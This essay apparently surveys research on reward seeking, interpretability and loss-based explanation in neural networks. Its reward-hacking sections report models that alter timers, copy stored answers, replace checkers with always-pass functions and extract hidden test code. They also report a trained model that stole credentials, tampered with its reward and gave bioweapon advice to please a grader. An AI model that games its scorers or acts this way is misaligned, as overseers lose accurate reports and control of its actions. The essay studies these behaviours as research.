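If the reward differs even slightly from the task, an agent that pursues reward can score higher than an agent that pursues the task. In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that gradient descent will therefore tend to select policies that choose actions for their expected reward. If one network would get a higher reward than another, or a lower loss, that is evidence that training will find it. Lukas Finnveden added that when people grade an AI system's answers, the system can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will grade highest.

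Suppose a grader gives full marks to the intended answer in 980 of 1,000 tasks, but prefers a flattering wrong answer in the other 20. An agent that always does the task earns 980 points, while one that predicts the grader perfectly earns 1,000. Turner's point about red objects does not apply here, because doing the task and earning reward no longer always coincide. The CoinRun agents trained with 2% of coins placed randomly show that even small differences in reward can matter. But predicting a grader is probably harder than seeing a coin, and an agent whose predictions fail in 30 tasks earns only 970 points, fewer than the agent that always does the task. Steve Byrnes, replying to Finnveden, made the related point that other influences on training, such as regularisation, can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

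Some algorithms do plan for reward, by predicting what would happen after various sequences of actions and choosing the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument does not cover these algorithms, but the reward they predict may differ from the reward they would get. A planner that relied on the CoinRun critic would probably have gone to the wall and ignored the coin.

Algorithms that do not plan, such as REINFORCE and PPO, can still produce a network that responds to reward. For example, a network might be trained to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a point, where the rewarded lever sometimes changes. If the network receives its past rewards as an input, training will favour the rule "stay after a reward, switch after a miss". If the rewarded lever changes from left to right after 50 of 100 pulls, a network that follows this rule and starts on the left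 earns 99 points, while one that always pulls the left lever earns 50. The weights stay fixed during all 100 pulls, so the trained network follows the reward without further training.

More capable agents might also come to understand how reward affects their training. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to seek raspberries and comes across a blueberry that carries a much larger reward. He argues that the agent might avoid the blueberry because eating it would change what the agent seeks in future, much as people avoid things they might become addicted to. Jacob Cannell answered that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the larger reward, and would go for the blueberry unless something else outweighed that reward. They disagree about what the agent uses its predictions for, since an agent that can predict reward may still choose actions for some other reason.

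### Language models that exploit their scorers

Language models provide a better test of these arguments than CoinRun, because they can reason about how someone will score their work. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve the models' coding and other skills, and a program often scores the work. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

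Someone who knows how a scorer works can predict the kinds of exploit that would work against it. If the scorer times a program, the model could alter the timer, and if the scorer compares the output with a stored answer, the model could copy that answer. *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes both exploits in a task to make a piece of code faster. In another case, a model replaced the function that checked its solutions with one that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program for every problem.

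It is harder to predict how often this will happen. In the timed task, the model cheated in 6 of 24 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%, and we could not have predicted it from knowing how the scorer works. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" likewise encourage models to guess, but do not determine how often they guess.

METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software for running agents. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

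METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
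| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate that counts cheating as success is more than 20 times the usual one, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. To predict what the model will do, we have to consider what the scorer accepts, while the usual estimate is meant to reflect what METR intended. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Its results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing a high score for its own sake or had learned particular tricks that worked in training.

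### Training a model where cheating pays

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what reward hacking in training leads to. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew it could cheat, and called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, which anyone who knew about the flaws could have predicted. Its behaviour in simulations went much further. In one simulation, based on a real incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, it stole credentials, used the site to try to get the answer key, and tried to take over the grader. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on building biological weapons. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire for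 a high score.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, and it supports Christiano's expectation that training can select for pursuing reward. Turner had allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common, and he wrote that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models. Hacker-Opus started out as a language model and was trained on a broad range of tasks. A language model's pretraining text includes descriptions of graders and tests, so reinforcement learning does not have to create the idea of a grader from nothing.

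But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misaligned action would have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task. Its misalignment was very hard to detect in ordinary alignment tests.

Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. This is good evidence that the added training caused the attacks, but it does not show whether rewarding cheating was responsible or whether more reinforcement learning of any kind would have had the same effect. To find out, one would compare Hacker-Opus with a model given the same amount of training in environments where it could not cheat.

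A model's tendency to cheat can also change without any reward for cheating. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models later hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. If this holds up, two models trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward function could differ in how readily they cheat because they had earlier been trained on different documents.

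### The same behaviour under different instructions

How a model generalises from bad behaviour also depends on the instructions that accompany that behaviour in training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study in which Betley and others trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and others did not find this effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

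The desired output is insecure code in both cases, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts it. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a helpful assistant would write such code for a student who asks for it, while only a careless or malicious one would slip it into ordinary work. A model that learns the second pattern may therefore take on a more generally malicious character.

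Developers use the same idea against reward hacking. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that permits the bad behaviour, such as a statement that hacking is allowed in coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used this technique in production reinforcement learning, citing a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others. The scorer can accept the same exploits with or without the instruction, so if the model behaves differently elsewhere, a change in the reward would not be the cause.

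Dubiński and colleagues found that such instructions work less well than they seem to. They trained models on three sets of bad examples with inoculation prompts, and the models gave aligned answers to ordinary questions. But the models gave misaligned answers again when the test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, sometimes even when the two prompts had opposite meanings. The model trained on insecure code for educational purposes also gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

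Diluting the bad examples had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When it had to format its answers as a Python string, as if writing code, 22.3% of them were misaligned, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes and put poisonous ingredients only in the fish dishes, which made up 20% of the recipes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip.

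These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts and often writes out its reasoning first. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on their own answers, or included written reasoning in the training data, misalignment was generally less frequent but did not disappear.

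## What tracing internal mechanisms adds, and its limits

A model that gives misaligned answers only when the prompt mentions fishing will pass every test that leaves fishing out. Someone who had read its training data might guess the condition, but few outsiders have access to that data. The weights that produce the bad answers are in the network whatever the prompt, so researchers might find the cause there without first finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Their finding is useful only if they can show that the mechanism they describe produces the behaviour and that no other description fits the evidence just as well.

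### How researchers test a proposed mechanism

A quantity inside a network can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers therefore remove the quantity, replace it or copy it from another run, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Most methods for finding circuits build on a technique called activation patching. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it takes three runs:

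1. The network processes the original prompt, and the researchers save its internal activity (the clean run).
2. The network processes a similar prompt that lacks the information the behaviour depends on (the corrupt run).
3. The researchers copy the activity of one component from one of these runs into the other, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.

Suppose a prompt contains the words "lamp river seven chalk" and later "lamp river seven", and the network correctly predicts "chalk". A corrupt version of the prompt replaces the earlier passage with unrelated words. In this invented example, the logit of "chalk" is 4 points above that of a rival word in the clean run and equal to it in the corrupt run. Copying one attention head's clean activity into the corrupt run raises the gap from 0 to 3, so the head is nearly sufficient for the behaviour. Copying its corrupt activity into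 the clean run might lower the gap only from 4 to 3, because another head can do the same job, which makes the first head hardly necessary. An experimenter who ran only this second test would probably dismiss the first head.

Researchers can also set a component's activity to zero or to its average. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that this choice can change which circuit researchers find. For instance, the component's activity may never be zero in ordinary use, so performance could drop because the edit is unusual.

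In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain what evidence about internal mechanisms supports, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in a layer correlates with refusal, researchers can use it to predict refusals, but an earlier layer might cause both the activity and the refusals. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity does affect refusal on the prompts tested. However, other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may not carry over to a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards).

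### Four requirements for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four requirements that distinguish mechanistic explanations from others. The last column applies them to loss-based explanation.

| Requirement | What it means | Does a loss-based explanation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network itself, not the software around it | Yes, if it is about the network's output probabilities |
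| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | No |
| Causal-mechanistic | It follows the causes step by step, without gaps | No |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong | Yes, if it specifies the data and the inductive bias |

The loss and the training data are real, but they are not parts of the trained network. A loss-based explanation also connects what training rewarded to what the network does without describing the steps between input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare two explanations of why a metal rod expands when heated. The first cites the law that metals expand with heat. Only the second is causal-mechanistic, as it describes how the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod.

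They give Varma and colleagues' account of grokking as an example of an explanation that is not ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of circuit efficiency. This is debatable, because Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights had to be to produce logits of a given size, and both the weights and the logits are in the network. Their account more clearly fails the causal-mechanistic requirement, since they do not know how the memorising circuit works.

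An explanation that fails these requirements may still be a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use them to define a field and do not suggest that other approaches are useless. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they count appealing to general laws of neural networks as a virtue in an explanation, and they find that current work on mechanisms often neglects this.

### The case for mechanisms

Training on next-word prediction explains why a model tends to produce probable text, but not why GPT-4 corrected one sentence and garbled the next. Researchers who have the weights can investigate a single output by rerunning the prompt with one internal activation changed, which doctors cannot do with a patient who has already taken a drug. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless consider most claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers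 can easily check what a specific edit does to the output, but it is much harder for them to know whether the edit changed only the concept they meant to change.

Knowing a network's mechanism can also help predict its outputs on unfamiliar inputs, where the training loss doesn't determine them. Someone who knows that Nanda and colleagues' network adds with cosine waves can work out its answers to sums outside the training data. This works only if the network uses the same circuit for new inputs.

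Researchers can predict the result of an edit only if they know something about the parts they are editing. Even then, the predictions can fail. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for familiar names, several edits had the effect the circuit implied, but one did not.

Tracing internal mechanisms would be even more useful if it revealed something that behaviour had not yet shown. Nanda and colleagues did this on a small scale when they saw the addition circuit forming long before test accuracy rose. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests a pattern of false answers about famous people, but the evidence for it is still weak.

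The model-level requirement is also limiting, because people usually deal with systems in which a language model writes out its reasoning, calls other programs and reads the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of the model alone to be insufficient for some of these systems, and for groups of interacting agents. For example, a model may take hundreds of steps to cheat on a programming task, and a circuit that explains one word of its reasoning explains very little of how it cheated.

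### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A small example shows how two circuits can both pass. Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Active when | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least one input is 1 | 0.5 |
| B | Both inputs are 1 | −0.5 |
| C | Only the first input is 1 | 0.5 |
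| D | Only the second input is 1 | 0.5 |

The network outputs 1 if the weighted total is above 0.25. Every answer is still right if we keep only neurons A and B, or only C and D, but the algorithm seems to be "at least one but not both" with A and B, and "the first alone or the second alone" with C and D. Neither pair is necessary, because the other gives the same answers without it. Of the 15 possible groups of neurons, six reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

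A single circuit can have more than one interpretation. We could describe A and B as logical operations ("or" and "and") or as counting ("one or more" and "two or more"). These descriptions would disagree if there were a third input, but this network has only two.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether real trained networks have this problem. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. A mechanistic explanation has to specify both an algorithm and the circuit, or part of the network, that carries it out. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation and check it against the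 field's usual criteria. Neither approach led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, individual circuits had several valid interpretations, and incompatible algorithms passed the same causal tests.

Researchers have also reached incompatible conclusions in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how Chughtai and others (2023) and Stander and others (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and explained the same model in ways that both seemed valid but relied on inconsistent mechanisms.

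The problem extends beyond toy networks to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) asked models from three families ordinary questions and tested every subset of the groups of neurons that researchers would report as the cause of an answer (1,023 subsets for a group of ten). Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

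One reply is that the network has a single true mechanism and the tests fail to identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, and they want explanations to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. In the four-neuron example, the ideal explanation would be that the network computes the answer in two ways and adds the results. This resolves the choice between the two pairs, but not the choice between "and" and "two or more".

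Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose ways to choose between rival explanations. One is to prefer an explanation that is hard to vary, meaning that any small change would either make it fit the data worse or add more complexity than the improvement in fit is worth. This would rule out many contrived explanations, but the two pairs of neurons are equally accurate and about equally simple.

Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence usually leaves several possible explanations, and ask researchers to state which ones their experiments cannot distinguish. A new kind of experiment may later tell them apart. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

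Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed position, that an explanation need only predict the network's behaviour or let people control it, so several explanations could be acceptable at once. According to Joshi and colleagues, some interpretability researchers have recently moved in this direction and now judge their methods by measurable results rather than by whether they yield understanding. That is reasonable if the goal is to make a model refuse more often. But it gives up part of the original case for tracing mechanisms, because two circuits that predict equally well on the tested inputs may predict differently on new ones.

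### Whether a circuit holds for other inputs

Researchers usually use a narrow set of prompts to look for a circuit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility that the variable they find might exist only for those prompts. More powerful search methods increase this risk because they can overfit, much as a network can memorise its training data.

There is some evidence that circuits found inside a model can fail when the inputs change. One of the best-known circuits lets a small language model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which showed that this circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Miller and others on circuits that proved brittle when the inputs changed.

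Bayat Makou and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. They studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, copy a word from earlier in the prompt. They used five sets of words, four covering frequency bands from rare to common and one mixed, and ran an automatic search for circuits three times on each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, and those for rare words were systematically larger, so the models appeared to use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

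But the circuits found with one band generally also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The apparent specialisation came from the search, which removes connections one at a time. When connections are redundant, small differences in the input can change which ones are kept. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method found separate mechanisms in the six models where direct tests had confirmed them.

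Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can appear to work because of connections that are not part of it.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst might reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two studies varied different things, so both could be right. Copying a word is one of the simplest things a language model does, and circuits for more complicated tasks may transfer less well.

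### Short explanations and faithful ones

Even if researchers could identify a network's mechanism uniquely, the full description might be too long for anyone to understand. An explanation is useful partly because it is shorter than what it explains, and it can be shorter only where there is some regularity. A few cosine waves describe the addition network well, even though it has thousands of possible sums. Birthdays have no such regularity. Specifying one of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take about 8.5 million bits, about as much as the text of a long novel. A short explanation could describe how a language model retrieves birthdays, but not which date the model will give for each person.

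The same applies to any behaviour that depends on many separate facts or rules of thumb. Nobody knows how much of a large model is like this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that no explanation is best for every purpose. Someone making a model more polite can accept a rough account, while someone who must guarantee that it is safe needs a much more precise one. This is sensible, but it means explanations will be longest and hardest to check where the stakes are highest. An account that covers 99% of a model's answers would still leave out 10,000 in every million.

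A network might also rely on concepts that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the opposing conjecture that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour. They think the field needs at least a weak version of this principle to succeed, but say they offer no arguments for it.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues expect a "learning mechanics" to do for neural networks roughly what physics does for nature. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and add a third level, psychology, to study a model's abilities, personality and goals. Learning mechanics would start from the training process and predict aggregate quantities, such as the average loss, without following individual weights.

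Scaling laws are the most familiar example of such a prediction. In their simplest form,

loss = A × (amount of computation)^(−α)

where A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 0.89. A developer who measures losses of 3.00 and 2.67 in two runs, the second with ten times the computation, would then predict 2.38 for 100 times and 2.12 for 1,000 times. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because no model's loss can fall below the entropy of the text. It also predicts only an average. A network that decodes rot-2 perfectly and one that fails at it could both have a loss of 2.38.

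The law for the curvature of the loss surface has a more precise theoretical basis, because its plateau of 2/η follows from the learning rate η without a fitted constant. For a learning rate of 0.02, it predicts a plateau of 100. In experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce, three kinds of network learned to classify images at various learning rates, and each time the curvature levelled off at or just above the predicted value.

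Engineers already use some of this theory. Trying many learning rates on a very large network takes too much compute, and with the usual settings the best rate falls as the network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the starting weights and the learning rate so that the internal features change by a similar amount at every width. The best rate then stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it with a small network and use it for a large one.

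Simon and colleagues do not expect this theory to describe everything, and they compare a theory that did to a map as large as the world. They think it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. Those are often the networks whose mechanisms researchers know best. However, they do count Morwani and colleagues' work on modular addition as a contribution to the theory.

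Some researchers hope that learning mechanics and interpretability will help each other. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that circuits occupy particular parts of the network, and that each feature or circuit is active on only a few inputs. Learning mechanics might show when training produces networks like this. In return, interpretability finds mechanisms for learning mechanics to explain. In an early example, Muşat and colleagues took induction heads, a circuit that others had found, and predicted how the time it takes to form depends on the context length. No one can yet make such a prediction for most circuits in large language models.

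## Whether explanation by a loss is teleological, causal or only descriptive

To explain a circuit by saying that it lowers the loss is to explain it by its result. This looks like teleological explanation, which explains a feature by the goal or function it serves. Philosophers have long found such explanations puzzling, because causes come before their effects. For example, Nanda and colleagues' addition network began to rely on cosine waves after about 1,400 epochs, but its test loss became low only thousands of epochs later, so the low test loss cannot have produced the waves.

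*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) applies Aristotle's four kinds of cause to trained networks. The material cause is the architecture, the formal cause is the algorithm, the efficient cause is the optimisation process that produced the network, and the final cause is the task it solves. For the addition network, these are a one-layer transformer, the cosine waves, gradient descent with weight decay, and modular addition. A loss-based explanation seems to rely on the final cause, but this is not puzzling if we can restate the explanation in terms of the efficient cause.

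### How past success explains present structure

Biologists face the same puzzle when they write that the heart is for pumping blood. A common answer is that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. On this account, "for" refers to what earlier hearts did, not to anything in the future.

*Evolution as Explanation* (2022) makes a related distinction in neuroscience. A function-based explanation assumes a goal for the nervous system, such as representing the natural environment efficiently, and identifies what would achieve it. A process-based explanation describes how natural selection produced the result. Both can be useful, but mixing them can make natural selection look goal-directed, which it is not.

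"The network has this circuit because it lowers the loss" can mean that gradient descent strengthened weaker versions of the circuit earlier in training because they lowered the loss. This is an ordinary causal claim, and it could be false. The circuit might be left over from the random starting weights, or be a side effect of a change that lowered the loss in some other way.

Training resembles natural selection only loosely. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare evolution with a simple learner that tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. If two responses start with a weight of 1 each and a success adds 1, the successful response's share of the total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, much as a successful type makes up more of the next generation. But next-word training does not work by trial and error, because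 the loss does not depend on which word the model would have chosen. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead treats the random starting weights as the variation. Training selects among them and settles in a local minimum, but unlike evolution it cannot generate new variation. These differences do not undermine the causal reading, which requires only that effects on the loss determined how the weights changed.

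A history of selection can leave a circuit's function unclear. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Training in CoinRun likewise selected agents that reached the coin, but it may have selected them for running right. Researchers have to test a particular agent on altered levels or look inside it to find out which tendency led to its reward. The causal reading therefore depends on facts about the mechanism that researchers can't learn from the reward alone.

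### Changing the objective

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the philosopher James Woodward's widely used test for causes. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. To apply the test to a loss-based explanation, we can ask whether the network would have behaved differently if engineers had trained the same architecture on the same data with a different objective.

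The answer depends on the alternative. Take a context in which the next word is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time:

| Loss | Best probability for A |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70% |
| Squared error | 70% |
| 1 − the probability given to the actual next word | 100% |

With the last of these losses, a model that gives A a probability of q has an average loss of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when q = 1. Replacing cross-entropy with this loss would therefore change the ideal prediction, whereas squared error would keep it at 70/30. So it is slightly misleading to explain the 70/30 prediction by cross-entropy. The relevant cause is that the true probabilities give the lowest average loss, a property cross-entropy shares with squared error.

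Researchers have run surprisingly few experiments of this kind on the cases in dispute. Nanda and colleagues ran one when they trained networks on the same sums without weight decay, and the networks no longer grokked. For the cipher errors, the closest experiment is McCoy and colleagues' comparison of o1 with earlier models, but those models probably differed from o1 in many ways besides the objective.

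In reinforcement learning, an experimenter cannot change the reward and hold the data fixed, because an agent trained on a different reward will act differently and so produce different data. A fair test would keep the game and starting weights the same and count any change in the data as part of the reward's effect.

The architecture can pass the same test, so the loss need not be the only cause. Zhong and colleagues kept the loss and data the same, changed the strength of attention, and found that networks switched between two algorithms for addition.

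### What the weights screen off

The same definition of a direct cause leads to an objection. If "everything else" includes the weights, no change to the objective can affect any output. Philosophers would say that the weights screen off the training history:

P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights)

Suppose that 90% of networks trained on one objective decline to answer a certain question, but only 20% of those trained on another do. Someone who knows only a network's objective should make very different predictions in the two cases. If they also had the weights, they could run the network, and knowing the objective would not improve their prediction. If a programmer had typed in the same weights by hand, the network would give the same answers without any training. A critic might conclude that only the mechanism explains what the network does.

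This argument would also rule out explanations we accept. Once we know the activity in a network's last hidden layer, the earlier layers make no further difference to the output either, but nobody concludes that circuits in the earlier layers explain nothing. Whenever a cause works through an intermediate step, a complete description of that step screens off the cause. The objection shows that the loss affects outputs indirectly, through the weights, and defenders of loss-based explanation can accept that.

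They can also reply that there are two separate questions. The first is why GPT-4 wrote "own" where the encrypted message had "owl", and the weights and the prompt are enough to answer it. The second is why GPT-4 tends to replace improbable words with probable ones. Answering that requires explaining how it came to have weights with that tendency rather than other weights, which the weights alone can't do. Similarly, in medicine, the shape of a patient's red blood cells explains why they block a vessel, while the protection that the sickle-cell gene gives against malaria explains why the gene is common in some populations.

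Knowing every weight also does not necessarily provide a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the whole computation can be traced for any network and any input, and that this trace amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They do not usually consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers want a shorter description in terms of features and circuits, but the training history may still add information that this description lacks. For example, someone who knows only that a model decodes ciphers one letter at a time could predict its errors better by learning which ciphers were common in its training data.

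### A loss for every function

The causal reading assumes that the loss in the explanation is the one that guided training. Without some such restriction, the claim that a network minimises a loss is empty. Take any function g, and define the loss of a network f as

average of (f(x) − g(x))²

Any function g minimises a loss that measures distance from g, because its own loss is zero. Suppose a network gives 6 as the answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. It still minimises its distance from a function that gives the same answers. We can do the same for a network's weights by penalising any difference from the ones it has. Every network is therefore optimal by some standard, and calling it optimal is informative only if we chose the standard without looking at the network.

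Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over those who study brains, because engineers write the loss before training starts. But a researcher who has seen the results can still adjust the constraints, such as the measure of simplicity, the estimate of what was in the training data, or the importance of each phase of training, until the observed behaviour comes out as the best available. Wurgaft and colleagues' late correction for three of their maps is a small example, so the improved fit on those maps is not evidence for the formula.

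A testable explanation therefore needs a loss, a training distribution and an inductive bias specified in advance, and a result that would count against it. Varma and colleagues met this standard when they predicted that a network would lose an ability if training continued on too little data.

### Adaptive stories and Bayesian minds

Biologists had a similar argument decades earlier. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design natural selection could achieve. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support the dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. A dome on rounded arches produces these spaces whether or not there are pictures to put in them, but the mosaics in St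 Mark's fit them so well that the spaces can seem to have been designed for the pictures.

The cipher errors are more like spandrels than adaptations, because the loss does not reward them. McCoy and colleagues explain them as by-products of learning English well and rare ciphers badly. A loss-based explanation can allow for such by-products as long as it does not assume that training favoured everything a network does.

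Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection was the most important mechanism of evolution, but objected that biologists rarely let any result count against an adaptive explanation. In one of their examples, Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the stuffed bird and their own mates less each time. Barash argued that this was because a rival threatens a male's chances of fatherhood mainly before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had instead learned to recognise the stuffed bird. Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

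When Morton and others tried to repeat the result with a related species, the males did not attack their mates. The researchers then proposed that aggression was too risky for these males because replacement mates were scarcer, so opposite results were both treated as evidence of adaptation.

Gould and Lewontin also criticised the habit of blaming a failed explanation on ignorance of the organism's environment. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, attributed unexplained details of snail shells to differences in habitat too slight for people to recognise. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggested that unknown training data might explain GPT-4's unexpectedly low score on rot-13. Anyone with access to the training data could easily check their suggestion, unlike Wallace's.

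Some biologists thought the attack on adaptationism was itself unfair. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, answered it with a parody whose subtitle calls it "a rhetorical programme". A more substantial defence is that some optimality models make precise predictions from constraints that biologists have measured separately. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, describes one by G. A. Parker, who wanted to explain why dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. A male that continues for longer fertilises more eggs, but with diminishing returns, and has to wait longer before he can look for another female. Parker found that searching and guarding took 156 minutes per cycle, measured how fertilisation increased with copulation time, c, and looked for the value of c with the highest

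eggs fertilised / (156 + c)

The model predicted 41 minutes. It could have given 10 or 100, so the comparison with the observed 36 was a real test. The five-minute gap is not very surprising, because rates like this change slowly near their maximum. If fertilisation rose as 1 − e^(−0.0635c) after c minutes of mating, an invented curve that also gives a best time of 41 minutes, flies that stopped at 36 would still achieve 99.5% of the highest rate. Selection acts only weakly on differences this small, just as gradient descent only weakly favours one of two solutions with almost the same loss.

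Psychologists have had a similar dispute. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), by Matt Jones and Bradley Love, criticises attempts to explain human thought from rational principles without reference to psychological or neural processes. Jones and Love argue that Bayesian models of this kind are far too unconstrained, because the modellers make little use of data on mental processes and generally do not measure the environment to which the mind is supposed to be adapted. The modellers also build strong assumptions into the set of hypotheses a person is supposed to consider, and seldom compare models of the same task.

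Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that the position under attack does not exist. They wrote that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and representations, attend closely to the environment and compare models rigorously. One of them, Thomas Griffiths, later worked with Prabhakar and McCoy on a good example of this practice, the experiment that separated memory, probability and miscounting in GPT-4's cipher errors. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, restated that they were criticising work that neglects mechanism and favoured work that combines mechanism with rational analysis. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, another commentary, argues that Jones and Love should have gone further, because researchers of many kinds call human judgements optimal after seeing the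 data.

Loss-based explanation can avoid one of these problems, because a network's training data are stored in files whose contents someone could count. But outsiders without the files have to estimate what is in them, much as psychologists estimate the environment in which human minds evolved.

### Outcomes that do not depend on the path

A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom. We can explain why it is there from the shape of the bowl, without knowing where it started. The philosopher Elliott Sober named this kind of explanation in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). As Rice quotes him, a causal explanation shows how an event actually came about, while an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have happened under a variety of causal scenarios.

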